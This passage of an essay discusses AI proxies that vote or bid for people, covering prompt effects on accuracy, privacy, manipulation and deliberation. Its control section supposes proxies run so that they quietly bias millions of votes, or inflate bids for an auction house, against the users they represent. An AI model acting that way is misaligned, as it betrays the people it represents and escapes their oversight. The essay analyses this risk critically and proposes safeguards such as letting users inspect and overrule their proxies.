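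A proxy's accuracy also depends on its instructions. In the course experiment, telling a model to list the relevant preferences before answering raised its accuracy from about 60% to 72%. Without that instruction, the proxy produced no statistically significant benefit. The students' descriptions were the same in both cases, so a student couldn't tell from her own text how well the proxy would represent her. A school could test several versions of the instructions against students' own answers, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

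### Control and privacy

Whoever runs a proxy can use such choices for their own benefit. An auction house that earns a share of sales would gain if proxies stopped multiplying their guesses by 0.75, because bids would rise. In an election, a company could slightly bias millions of votes on issues that few voters check. Letting people choose between independent proxies, inspect their votes and overrule them would reduce this risk, if people used these powers.

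People can also mislead their own proxies to get a better result. Huang and colleagues assume that bidders tell the truth, and suggest that free text might discourage manipulation because it is hard to work out which lie would help. That is a weak safeguard, since bidders could ask a language model to find one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a similar problem with auction rules learned by neural networks. Developers test these rules by searching for profitable lies, but a weak search can miss lies that a more thorough one would find, which makes the rule look safer than it is.

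Proxies also need private information. Li and colleagues warn that a short conversation may be enough to predict personal characteristics the user never mentioned. Keeping the conversation on the user's own phone would help, but her votes can identify her too. In principle, 33 independent yes-or-no votes on evenly split issues have enough combinations to distinguish everyone on Earth. A system that votes on hundreds of issues would therefore have to hide each user's name and prevent anyone from linking her votes together.

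### Whether a proxy can replace deliberation

Collins and Schneier themselves warn against leaving decisions to AI, because democracy depends on human deliberation. People can change what they want during a discussion, when they learn about consequences they hadn't considered or have to justify a policy to those it would harm. If Slovic is right that people often construct preferences when they have to choose, Ana may have no view on the tram line for a proxy to discover. With a perfect record of her past opinions, the proxy could then predict only what she would say before thinking about it.

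Defenders of proxies can reply that existing elections don't guarantee much deliberation either. Few citizens have time to study hundreds of issues, so without a proxy they may vote hastily or not at all. A proxy could also handle routine questions and leave Ana more time for the important ones. But someone has to decide which questions are routine, and a proxy that relies on her old opinions may treat an issue as routine when she should reconsider it.

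A language model can instead support deliberation without voting for anyone. In the Habermas Machine, people read a draft, criticise it and can change their minds before judging the final statement. If their views move closer together, they may have learned from each other or accepted the model's wording. To help tell which happened, researchers could give similar groups drafts from different models and check whether the groups reach the same conclusions. They could also check whether people still hold those views months later.
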